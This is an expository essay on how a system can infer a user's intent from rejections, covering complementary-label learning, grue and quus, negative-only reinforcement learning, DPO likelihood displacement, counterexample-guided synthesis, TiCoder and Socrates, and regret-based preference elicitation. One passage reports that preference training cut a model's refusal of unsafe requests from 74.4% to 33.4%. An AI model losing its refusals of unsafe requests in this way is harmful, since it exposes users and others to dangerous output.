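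Learning from complementary labels works because many similar images share a correct class. If each wrong class is equally likely to appear as the complementary label, the labels on many pictures of a 7 will eventually rule out every digit except 7. The learner doesn't need nine rejections for any single picture.

Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, give a general formula. Let K be the number of classes, and let ℓ(j) be the loss, or penalty, that the classifier would receive on an image if j were its correct class. When the complementary label is k, the learner uses the adjusted loss

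ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(K) − (K − 1)ℓ(k).

If y is the correct class, k is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes, so the average of (K − 1)ℓ(k) is the sum of the losses for every class except y. Subtracting this from the sum over all K classes leaves ℓ(y), the loss the learner would have used if it had been given the correct class.

Each label still gives little information. With ten equally likely classes, "not a 3" provides 0.15 bits, compared with 3.3 for the correct label. In the 2017 experiments, Ishida and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on 500 images per digit, setting aside a quarter of them to tune the method. The classifiers were right about 95% of the time when distinguishing three digits. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 59% with all ten, still far above the 10% expected from guessing.

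The proof assumes that each wrong class is equally likely to be the complementary label. According to the 2019 paper, learning is impossible without some assumption about how these labels arise. The paper also describes a way to satisfy this one, which is to pick a class at random, ask a person whether the image belongs to it, and use each "no" as a complementary label.

Hutton and colleagues observe that a "no" under bandit feedback gives exactly the same information as a complementary label. In research on complementary labels, an annotator or the environment supplies the label, but in a rejection loop the producer chooses what the user will judge. The producer normally proposes what it thinks is most likely to be right, so its guesses don't meet that research's assumption about how labels are chosen.

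For example, a producer might mistake a certain style of 7 for a 1 and propose 1 every time. Each rejection then shows only that the digit is not a 1. The adjusted loss treats the other nine digits alike because none has been rejected, so more images of this kind don't help the learner find the 7. The producer can try another digit after a rejection, but it starts with those it rates most likely and may take a long time to reach one it rates as unlikely.

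Rejecting a producer's most probable guess can give more information than rejecting a random one. If the producer gives the digit 1 a probability of 60% and the user rejects it, the "no" carries 1.3 bits, almost nine times as much as the rejection of a digit picked at random from ten equally likely ones. The 2019 paper warns of the opposite problem with human annotators, who may choose wrong labels that are too obvious to be useful. Some methods can handle labels that favour some wrong classes over others, but they require an estimate of the bias, which is hard to get from annotators. A producer can record how likely it was to make each guess and weight the rejections accordingly, though this can't correct for labels it never proposes.

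The producer could meet the assumption by guessing at random, but with ten classes, about nine in ten guesses would be wrong. Random guessing would be useless for a task such as writing a letter, because almost every random string of characters is gibberish that the user would reject whatever kind of letter they wanted.

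## What rejections leave open and how the prior fills it

The argument for convergence also requires the producer to fill in what the rejections leave open the same way the user would. Suppose a user has rejected ten drafts of a letter. Those rejections are consistent with only these ten drafts being wrong, and equally consistent with every possible draft being wrong. If m possible drafts remain unjudged, there are 2^m ways to sort them into right and wrong, and the ten rejections fit all of them. Each way of sorting them is a candidate intent, and any given unjudged draft is right under half of these intents and wrong under the other half. A producer that considered them all equally likely would therefore learn nothing about the next draft, however many drafts the user had rejected.

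### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defines "grue" so that it applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two rules predict different colors for any emerald first examined after t. Similarly, a week of rejected exclamation marks fits both "no exclamation marks" and "no exclamation marks until Sunday, and no question marks after that".

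One reply is that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered that this depends on the language one starts from. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) would have to mention t to define "green". Critics respond that the two languages still differ, since a person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date. Goodman himself favored "green" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions and "grue" in none, which makes "green" better "entrenched". W. V. Quine appealed instead to an inborn sense of which things are similar. All these replies rely on something beyond the observations to choose between the rules.

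Saul Kripke applied a similar doubt to a person's own past usage in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* defines x quus y as x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* (Verheggen) describes someone who has only added numbers below 57 and who answers 125 when given "68 + 57". A sceptic suggests that the answer should be 5, because this person has always meant quus by "+". All their past answers fit both addition and quus.

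The sceptic accepts that the person's memory and arithmetic are sound, and asks what fact makes it true that they meant plus. One reply is that they would have said 125 if asked. Kripke objects that such dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add, and that they include dispositions to make mistakes. He finds a solution in Wittgenstein, which is that other speakers may say a person means plus if the person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Wright (1984) argues that this does not restore the objective meaning that the sceptic attacked, because a community cannot supply it any more than a single speaker can.

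A quus-like program for removing duplicates is easy to write. It could delete every repeated number from lists of fewer than 57 items and return [5] for lists of 57 or more. It would pass every test on a short list. A user with a definite view about long lists can try one with 60 items and reject the result, but that doesn't rule out a program that switches at 61 items.

### Why generalizing needs a bias

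Mitchell makes the same point about machine learning in his textbook. His water-sport example has 96 possible kinds of day, so there are 2^96 ways to sort them into good and bad. A learner that allows all of them faces the same even split as the producer of letters. It can classify the days it has seen but has no rational basis for classifying any others. Mitchell's learner can generalize only because it is limited to 973 rules, which leave out even a rule as simple as "sunny or cloudy".

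Mitchell uses "inductive bias" for the assumptions that let a learner go beyond its data. The learner's conclusions follow logically from the data only when these assumptions are added. A bias can exclude candidates, as in the water-sport example, or rank them. A language model mostly ranks them, because it gives every possible text some probability, however small. Its ranking resembles Goodman's entrenchment because it comes largely from the text the model was trained on.

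### What a penalty does inside a language model

In an ordinary chat, a rejection only adds to the text the model reads before its next attempt. In training, a rejection can change the model itself, and the effect on its ranking is easy to calculate.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token v a score z_v, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

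π_v = e^(z_v) / S, where S is the sum of e^(z_u) over all tokens u.

Suppose a checker rejects an output in which the model chose token y, and let p be the probability of y. The simplest penalty adjusts every logit in the direction that lowers p. The derivative of p with respect to the logit of y is p − p², or p(1 − p). With respect to the logit of any other token v, it is −pπ_v. A step of size η therefore changes the logits as follows:

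- the rejected token's logit falls by ηp(1 − p);
- every other token's logit rises by ηpπ_v.

So each alternative gains probability in proportion to what it already had. Suppose the model gives "6" a probability of 0.6, "7" a probability of 0.3 and "2" a probability of 0.1, and the checker rejects "6". The table shows the result of one step with η = 1, of ten such steps, and of deleting "6" outright.

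| Token | Start | First change in logit | After one step | After ten steps | If "6" is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.30 | +0.18 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.10 | +0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

In the first step, about 86% of the probability taken from "6" goes to "7", even if the user wanted "2". Deleting "6" would leave "7" three times as likely as "2", but the penalty increases that ratio because it boosts the likelier token more. After ten penalties for "6", "2" is less likely than it was at the start. The checker can then reject "7" too, but some of the probability returns to "6" because a penalty makes a token less likely without ruling it out.

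### Training only on wrong answers

This kind of penalty can work very well. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection. The models made eight attempts at each problem, and an automatic checker marked each attempt right or wrong. One version of the training only penalized wrong attempts, and another only rewarded right ones. The researchers compared these versions with standard methods that do both, including GRPO.

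They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and two sets of competition problems:

| Test | Attempts | Before training | Penalize wrong only | Reward right only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| MATH | 256 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 10.3 |
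| AIME 2025 | 256 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| AMC23 | 1 | 41.0 | 60.9 | 62.6 | 61.7 |
| AMC23 | 256 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |

Penalties alone produced almost all of GRPO's improvement on the first attempt. They also preserved the variety that helps when a model can try many times, whereas rewarding only right answers reduced it. (AIME 2025 has just 30 problems, so the gain from 46.7% to 53.3% is two problems.)

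Zhu and colleagues explain the result by the model's prior. Penalties move probability from wrong answers to alternatives that were already likely under the model, and in mathematics these are often right. The results for Qwen3-4B support this explanation, because the penalties seem to have brought out an ability that the model already had. In its "thinking" mode, the model solves 94.5% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode switched off, and penalties alone brought it to 94.0%, while rewarding only right answers brought no improvement.

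The checker in these experiments had the correct final answers, and a single pass through the training problems produced 60,000 attempts for it to check. A person rejecting drafts has no answer key and far fewer drafts to judge. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are already strong at mathematics. Performance fell when training on penalties alone continued for hundreds of steps, but adding back a tenth of the usual reward for right answers prevented the decline.

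*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) reports a similar instability in a coding agent. The experiment reduced the credit for some passing solutions without reducing the penalties for failures. Over 30 training steps, the model's choices became much more random and its average attempt grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens. Its pass rate on a software benchmark fell from 56.5% to 48.8% within two steps and then recovered to 56.2%. A version that restored the lost credit reached 62.2%.

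### When only the rejections are reliable

Many checkers can catch errors but can't confirm that an answer is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the public tests that come with programming problems. A program that fails any of these tests is wrong, but one that passes them all may still be wrong. Of the programs Qwen3-4B wrote before training that passed the public tests, about a fifth were wrong in one collection and almost two-thirds in another.

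Xu and colleagues therefore penalize failures and give no direct reward for passes. They scale each penalty by the share of the model's 16 attempts at that problem that passed. If all 16 failed, the penalty is zero, because the failures show which outputs to avoid but not which ones should become more likely instead. Removing this scaling made the results worse.

On the first of the two collections, the trained model solved 67.0% of problems within 512 attempts, compared with 51.1% before training and 48.5% after GRPO. On a single attempt, however, it solved only 26.9%, compared with 25.0% before training and 37.2% after GRPO. Xu and colleagues conclude that their method lets the model solve problems previously out of its reach. But a right answer that never appeared in 512 attempts may still have had a small probability. For someone judging one output at a time, the modest gain on the first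 attempt matters more.

The scaling also shows that the method learns nothing from a problem if the prior is so far from the intent that the checker rejects every attempt.

### Near-misses

Some wrong answers teach more than others. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared them using multiple-choice science questions. They trained one copy of a language model on right answers and another on wrong answers. For each new question, they chose the option with the highest score from the first copy relative to the second. Training Mistral-7B on right answers alone raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, while using both copies raised it to 81%. Increasing the number of wrong examples from 64 to 128 added almost 15 percentage points. The method worked about as well when the first copy had no extra training, so the wrong answers accounted for most of the gain.

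Hamdan and Yuret then varied how plausible the wrong answers were. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a plausible wrong answer is "salt water", and an implausible one is "is playing the piano", which comes from an unrelated test. Even unrelated answers raised accuracy to about 70%, but plausible ones helped most. Hamdan and Yuret think a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so the model must already have known the right answers and learned to separate them from tempting alternatives. The test also made this easier, because the right answer was always one of the options.

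Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. They paired these with correct solutions and used the pairs to train three other models that had already had reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gained about two percentage points on average across seven benchmarks. Convincing wrong solutions were the only kind they compared that improved all three models. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise found that the benefit of adding a wrong answer depended on which answer it was, not just on how many there were.

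These methods give the model more than a rejection, since Di and colleagues also show it a correct solution. In *ReNIO* (2026), training a student model on its incorrect attempts worked better than training it on its correct ones. But the training used distillation, in which a teacher model guides the student's choice of each token, so the student also learned what it should have written.

Another problem with a bare rejection of a near-miss is that most of the output may be right. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, trained a model to imitate 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers. It scored 41.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 10% for the standard Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 52.8% for a model that imitated correct solutions. The wrong solutions evidently contained a lot of good reasoning. Penalizing a whole solution discourages its good steps along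 with the bad ones, so Yang and colleagues use other models to find the correct steps and reduce the penalty for them. In a rejection loop, a user who rejects a three-page report over one wrong figure doesn't tell the producer which parts were right.

### Probability that moves to unwanted outputs

Penalties can also make a model favour outputs that are worse than the rejected one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. DPO widens the gap between their probabilities, but both can fall as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability must then go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement".

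In one experiment, researchers trained models to prefer "No" to "Never" as the reply to a single prompt. In the small model OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. This happened because the model stores each token as a list of numbers, and training moves the model's internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction cancels most of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, so the remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and may point towards "Yes".

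The same thing happened when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop. This seems to conflict with the evidence that models learn most from near-misses, although a wrong solution can look plausible without being close to the right one in the model's internal representation.

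Rejecting very unlikely outputs causes a different problem, the "squeezing effect", which concentrates probability on the most likely output. DPO and many other methods push down the logarithm of the rejected token's probability. This removes the factor p from the update, so the penalty stays large even when the token is already unlikely. In the three-token example, one unit step of this kind against "2" raises "6" from 0.60 to 0.71 and lowers "7" from 0.30 to 0.26, although nobody rejected "7". *SPS* (2026) describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect with a softmax function alone, so it does not require a large model, and reduced it by weakening penalties on responses that were already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, traces the effect to rejected answers that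 were too easy to dismiss.

Researchers disagree about what the basic update does to variety. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same formula as Zhu and colleagues, in which each alternative gains in proportion to its current probability. It argues that this "rich-get-richer" effect leads to an irreversible collapse onto the dominant answer. But Zhu and colleagues found that their model's choices stayed almost as varied as before training. The three-token example shows how both can happen. Penalties on "6", the initial favourite, first make the probabilities more even, then less even as "7" takes over. A model penalised mostly for its current favourites may therefore keep its variety for a long time.

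### Common and unusual intents

If each output is right under only one candidate intent, the prior limits how many rejections the user needs. Suppose the producer tries the candidates from most to least likely and deletes one after each "no". If the true intent has prior probability π, the producer reaches it after at most 1/π − 1 rejections, because at most 1/π candidates can have a probability of π or higher. An intent with prior probability 0.25 takes at most three rejections, however many candidates there are, but a very improbable one can take almost as many rejections as there are candidates. The view that language models already grasp human values amounts to saying that what people want usually has a high prior probability.

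In the duplicate-removal example, a user who wants every copy of a repeated number deleted can probably get that with a single "no". But suppose the list contains sensor readings in which 0 marks a missing measurement, and the user wants to keep every 0 in place but only one copy of each other number. The usual program, which keeps one copy of every number, is right for any list with at most one 0, so the user has no reason to reject its output until a list has two zeros. Even then, a bare "no" doesn't show that the zeros are the problem, and the producer's next guess may well be to delete every copy of any repeated number.

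## Rejection by counterexample in program synthesis

A "no" rules out more when it comes with a failing case and the correct result for it. If a user who wants every 0 kept says that [0,7,0] should stay as it is, the producer can drop both the program that keeps one copy of each number and the program that deletes every repeated number. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a standard method in program synthesis, uses such cases. A synthesizer proposes a program, and a checker compares it with a formal specification, which defines the correct results. If the checker finds an input on which the program fails, it returns that input as a counterexample. The synthesizer then searches for a program that handles this case and all the earlier ones. This repeats until the checker finds no fault.

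Suppose the task is to return the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The specification requires a result that is at least x, at least y and equal to one of them. The synthesizer can use x, y, addition and "if", and it tries shorter programs first.

| Round | Proposed program | Counterexample | Program's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x = 0, y = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | y | x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
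| 3 | x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | if x ≥ y then x, else y | none exists | | |

Each counterexample rules out more than the program that led to it. Together, the three rule out every program that only adds. Such a program has to add x and y exactly once each to return 1 in the first two cases, so it returns 2 in the third. In the last round, the checker proves that the program is right for every pair of numbers, which testing pairs one at a time could not prove.

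Other counterexamples would have ended the search sooner. If the checker had returned x = 1, y = 2 in the first round and x = 2, y = 1 in the second, those two cases would also have ruled out x + y, and the synthesizer would have reached the right program in round three.

A language model can serve as the synthesizer. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), a model writes heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a planning program's search. A checker tests each heuristic on training tasks, stops at the first violation and returns it to the model. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) found that counterexamples made models substantially better at working out regular expressions (patterns that match text), especially when the counterexamples came in clusters.

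### When the search must end

Jha and Seshia analyse when this kind of search succeeds. If there are finitely many candidate programs and every counterexample rules out at least one, the search must end. With infinitely many candidates, the search may go on forever, and for that case they use Gold's standard, identification in the limit. Their learner also receives a stream of correct examples, and each counterexample is something its current guess wrongly allows.

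What the learner can identify depends on which counterexamples the checker returns. Always returning the smallest one doesn't help, because a learner given any counterexample can find the smallest by asking about smaller inputs one at a time. But the learner can identify less if the checker looks only at inputs below a fixed size.

For example, suppose a user accepts either every whole number or every number up to some limit, and the checker tries only numbers below 1,000. If the limit is 5,000, the checker never finds a fault in the guess "every number". The learner could instead guess that the limit is the largest correct example so far, but then it would never settle on an answer if there were no limit. An unrestricted checker solves the problem, because it finds a fault in "every number" exactly when there is a limit. Like the restricted checker, a user who tries a program only on short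 lists will never catch one that goes wrong at 57 items.

Jha and Seshia also consider a checker that tests only inputs smaller than the largest correct example so far. Engineers do something similar when they run a simulation only as long as the longest run known to be good. This checker fails in the same case, since every number the user rejects is larger than every number the user accepts. If the learner can store everything it has received, the restriction never helps. Jha and Seshia argue that it can help a learner with limited memory, because the checker's answers depend on past examples and the learner can use those answers to recover examples it no longer stores.

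### The fewest cases that could be enough

A helpful teacher who knew the intent could choose the most useful cases. The teaching dimension, which Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns introduced, measures how many cases such a teacher would need. For each candidate, take the smallest set of correctly labelled examples that only this candidate fits. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets:

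TD(H) = max over h in H of (the fewest examples that only h fits).

Jha and Seshia prove that this number is a lower bound for CEGIS. No procedure is guaranteed to identify every candidate in H from fewer cases, because those cases would form a smaller teaching set.

For the four programs that remove duplicates, the teaching dimension is 1 if an example consists of a list and its correct result. Each program returns a different result for [4,2,3,2,1], so the correct result for that list identifies the intended program.

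The teaching dimension can also be as large as the number of candidates minus one. In the slide deck example it is 1, because the teacher can show the right combination. But suppose the user might also reject all 1,024 combinations. To teach that intent, the teacher must label every combination as wrong, since any combination left out could still be the right one. Adding this one candidate raises the teaching dimension from 1 to 1,024.

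A checker usually returns whichever counterexample it finds first, so a real search may need many more cases than the teaching dimension. Jha and Seshia also show that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

### A person in place of the checker

CEGIS needs a formal specification, and most people asking for a program don't have one. Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for translating an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. These range from single tests to complete mathematical descriptions. Lahiri argues that only the user can decide whether the specification is right, because there is nothing else to compare it with.

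Even Lahiri's own specification for removing every repeated number allows wrong results. It requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the original list, and no other numbers. For [1,2,3,2,4], this correctly rules out [1,2,3,4]. But it allows [1,1,3,3,4,4], because it doesn't limit how often a number may appear in the result. A CEGIS search could therefore end with a proof that a program meets the specification even though the user would reject the program's first output.

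Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An automated method found the gap by replacing the correct results in a set of tests with wrong ones and measuring how many of the wrong ones the specification rejected. The method needs correct results, which also have to come from someone who knows the intent.

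A person can also judge what the program does without writing a specification. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) had 20 non-programmers teach soccer tactics to a system through a mixed-reality headset. The system wrote a program from each person's spoken and acted demonstration, then ran it so the person could watch and correct it with another demonstration. Participants brought the programs closer to what they intended.

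Someone watching a program run sees only the situations that come up. Jha and Seshia distinguish an oracle that always returns a counterexample when the program is wrong from one that does so only if it can find one. A person is usually the second kind, so their silence doesn't show that the program is right. Tests written in advance have the same weakness. *DevIntent* (2026) measures how often code that passes all its stated tests still violates something the developer wanted but didn't state.

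### Choosing what to ask

In a rejection loop, the user knows the intent but not which candidates remain, so the user can't choose the most useful case as a teacher would. The producer doesn't know the intent, but it may know the remaining candidates, in which case it can look for an input on which they disagree and ask the user about it.

The four duplicate-removal programs show how much the choice matters. The table assumes that they are equally likely and that the user answers correctly.

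| Question to the user | How the four programs divide | Average information |
|---|---|---|
| What should [1,2,3] give? | All agree | 0 bits |
| Is [1,2,3,4] right for [1,2,3,2,4]? | 1 and 3 | 0.81 bits |
| Is [1,3,4] right for [1,2,3,2,4]? | 2 and 2 | 1 bit |
| What should [1,2,3,2,4] give? | 1, 1 and 2 | 1.5 bits |
| What should [4,2,3,2,1] give? | 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 2 bits |

The best list depends on how the user answers. If the user supplies the result, [4,2,3,2,1] identifies the intended program at once. If the user only says "yes" or "no", [1,2,3,2,4] is better, because one of its possible results divides the programs evenly.

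When each program gives one definite result, the average information in the user's answer is −Σ p log2 p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* informally describes choosing the question that maximizes this quantity as asking what the system knows least about. Finding the best questions is hard in general, so the paper's method picks the most informative one available at each step.

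In 2010, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues used distinguishing inputs, which are inputs on which candidate programs differ. They used them to reconstruct what deliberately obscured malware does, a task where checking a program against a full specification is difficult. FlashProg, from 2015, asks the user about such inputs. Le and colleagues also let their system ask about the program itself, such as whether it should use a particular column. The system gives priority to questions that lead to highly ranked programs, and stops asking when its confidence that another question would help is low.

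Later methods optimise the choice of question. *Neural Program Synthesis with Query* (2022) describes a 2020 method that picks the question whose least helpful answer removes the most programs. This limits the effect of an unhelpful answer but counts all programs equally. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) instead weights programs by the probability a language model assigns them and chooses the input expected to give the most information.

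The two approaches can lead to different questions. Suppose half of the remaining programs sort the result, but the model gives those programs a combined probability of only 1%. Asking about sorting is ideal if every program counts equally, but it yields only 0.08 bits under the model's prior, so the producer will probably ask about something else first. This saves most users a pointless question, but the few who do want sorting may have to wait for it.

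### TiCoder

A tool called TiCoder uses the procedure that Lahiri and colleagues introduced, in which the user's answers about tests eliminate programs. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes how TiCoder chooses the tests. The tool runs every candidate program on every test, counts how many pass and how many fail, and scores each test by dividing the smaller count by the larger. An even split scores 1, and a test on which all the programs agree scores 0. TiCoder asks the user about the test with the highest score.

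Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for the shared elements of two lists. In TiCoder, the user first confirms that [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3]. The user then answers "no" when asked whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2], which removes the programs that keep repeated elements. A user who had only tried lists without repeats would have had no reason to reject those programs.

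Fakhoury and colleagues tested this approach with 15 programmers, nine of them from academia. Each did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each, and had to pick the correct program from five or say that none was correct. With the first assistant, which simply showed all five programs, they were right 40% of the time. The second assistant first asked them to judge two tests and removed the programs that contradicted their answers, which raised their accuracy to 84%. The third asked them to supply the result for each test instead, and they were right 64% of the time, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement over the first.

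Elimination alone probably doesn't explain the rise from 40% to 84%. Correct answers still left three or four programs to choose from, so someone picking at random would have gone from a 20% chance to at most 33%. Seeing the tests probably also helped people understand the task and check the remaining programs. The researchers chose tests that would catch at least one faulty program, which a tool in ordinary use can't guarantee.

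People also found it easier to judge a result than to produce one. In one task, the program had to find the smallest non-negative integer missing from a sorted list. Everyone who saw the answer 0 for [1,2,4,6] correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the assistant had proposed 3, some people might have missed the mistake.

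A separate experiment replaced people with simulated users, whose answers came from a hidden correct program. The paper's abstract reports that when these users supplied the right result for each test they rejected, the share of benchmark problems with a correct top-ranked program rose by an average of 45.97 percentage points within five interactions. But the paper's figures for individual models average only about 33.5 points, and about 26 points when the users only accepted or rejected tests.

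These TiCoder results assume that the user never makes a mistake. On MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, GPT-4-turbo's score rose from 69.8% to 80.7% after one yes/no answer and to 83.1% after five. The model had written at least one correct program for 86.9% of the problems, so five answers brought the score close to the maximum possible from choosing among its programs.

### Multiple-choice questions

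A question can also describe a whole class of inputs and offer several possible behaviours. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that poses such questions. In one example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo to show what she means, but several programs fit that edit. Socrates then describes an imaginary photo of Alice and two other people. Alice is blonde, smiling and not on the far left. Person X is smiling and on the far left but isn't blonde, while person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor on the far left. The question is who should stay unblurred.

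| Candidate program | Who stays unblurred |
|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Only Alice |
| Blur everyone who isn't smiling | Alice and X |
| Blur everyone who isn't blonde | Alice and Y |
| Blur everyone who isn't on the far left | Only X |

The answer identifies one of the four programs. To build a question, Socrates searches for a simple condition under which as many pairs of programs as possible behave differently. It groups the programs by what they do under that condition and merges the groups into at most four of roughly equal size. It then finds a short description that separates each group from the others, and a language model writes the question in ordinary English. Choosing one of four equally likely groups gives two bits of information, twice as much as the best yes/no answer.

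Barnaby and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with a program equivalent to the intended one if there are finitely many candidates, the intended program is among them and the user always answers correctly. They tested it on 157 tasks that met these conditions. The tasks involved transforming tables and structured data, editing photos and searching for images, and Socrates found the intended program every time. Two earlier methods succeeded on about 77% of the table and data tasks, and a third on 85.5% of the image tasks. Most of these failures happened because the earlier methods asked only about a fixed set of inputs and stopped when the remaining programs agreed on those inputs, even if the programs differed on others.

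Choosing the questions well also kept the number of rounds low. For photo editing, Socrates started with about 1,100 candidates on average and needed 4.1 questions. Across all the tasks, the number of rounds doubled when it used any condition that separated two programs instead of searching for the best condition.

In one study, 18 computer science students correctly answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 64.1% of the questions that asked them to supply the result for a specific input. The paper's "38% more accurately" is the relative difference between these rates. The students spent about the same time on both kinds of question.

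Even at 88.5% accuracy, users can easily lose the intended program, because one wrong answer removes it. If errors are independent, a user answers four questions correctly about 61% of the time at that rate, and about 17% of the time at 64.1%. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) reduces this risk by scoring candidates instead of deleting them after one answer. It asks a language model, in place of a person, to compare possible outputs two at a time and favours the candidates that win the most comparisons, so one mistake doesn't necessarily rule out the intended program.

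Participants in the Socrates and TiCoder studies worked from a task description given to them by the researchers. The results therefore show how well people can apply an intent that is already stated, which may be easier than working out what they want themselves.

### Cases on which the candidates agree

Questions that separate the candidate programs can reveal only differences between them. Suppose every program a model writes keeps one copy of each number. They all return [0,7] for [0,7,0], so TiCoder gives any test on that list a score of 0. A user who wants to keep both zeros may never be asked about such a list, however many questions they answer correctly. If they ran one of the programs on real sensor readings, they might soon come across a list with two zeros.

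Most cases that come up in ordinary use reveal little, but judging them can expose a mistake that all the candidates share. If the cases are a random sample, judging them also shows roughly how often the program fails. Answers to chosen questions can't provide that estimate, because the producer picks unusual inputs on purpose.

Asking about every difference can also take more effort than a user wants to spend. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help another model choose between two programs without seeing their code. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Strict instructions to keep the tests simple and relevant cut the average to just under two, but those tests were less useful for choosing the better program.

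## Narrowing down preferences without finding them all

A producer doesn't have to ask about every difference between the remaining candidates, because some answers would not change the result. This matters most when the intent is a ranking. Someone looking for a flat may find several acceptable but like some better than others, so a rule that only sorts flats into right and wrong misses some of their preferences. Research on preference elicitation (asking people about their preferences in order to choose something for them) usually represents a ranking with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to options the user prefers.

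### Choosing between three flats

Suppose every flat has a score from 0 to 1 for its price and another for its commute, and higher scores are better. The user puts a weight w, between 0 and 1, on price and the rest on the commute:

u = w × (price score) + (1 − w) × (commute score).

The producer knows the scores but not w, so each value of w is a candidate intent. For each flat, the producer can work out the most by which it might fall short of the best flat available. If U is the set of utility functions that fit the user's answers so far, this maximum regret is

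MR(x) = the largest value of u(y) − u(x), over every u in U and every available option y.

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose maximum regret is smallest.

| Flat | Price score | Commute score | Utility | Maximum regret before any question | Maximum regret once the user prefers B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7w | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5w | 0.6 | 0.05 |
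| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Before the producer asks anything, the rule picks C, which is never more than 0.3 below the best flat. The producer then asks the user to compare A and B. If the user prefers B, then 0.8 − 0.5w is greater than 0.2 + 0.7w, so w is below 0.5. The rule now picks B. B falls furthest short of the best flat when w is almost 0.5, where B is worth about 0.55 and C is worth 0.6. If a shortfall of 0.05 is small enough, the producer can stop asking, although w could still be anything from 0 to 0.5. The opposite answer would have been just as useful, because A would then have been at most 0.05 below the best.

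Minimax regret doesn't necessarily pick the best flat. With a weight of 0.45, C is slightly better than B. A more cautious rule, maximin, would pick C because it guarantees 0.6, while B guarantees only 0.55. But choosing C over B gains at most 0.05 and can lose 0.2. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a study of decisions made in sequence, compared the two rules on randomly generated problems and found that minimax regret came much closer to the best result.

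### Rejections and thresholds

A user who rejects A without comment is comparing it with a standard that the producer can't see. Suppose the user rejects every flat whose utility is below some threshold t. Rejecting A then shows that 0.2 + 0.7w < t, and what the producer can learn about w from this depends on t.

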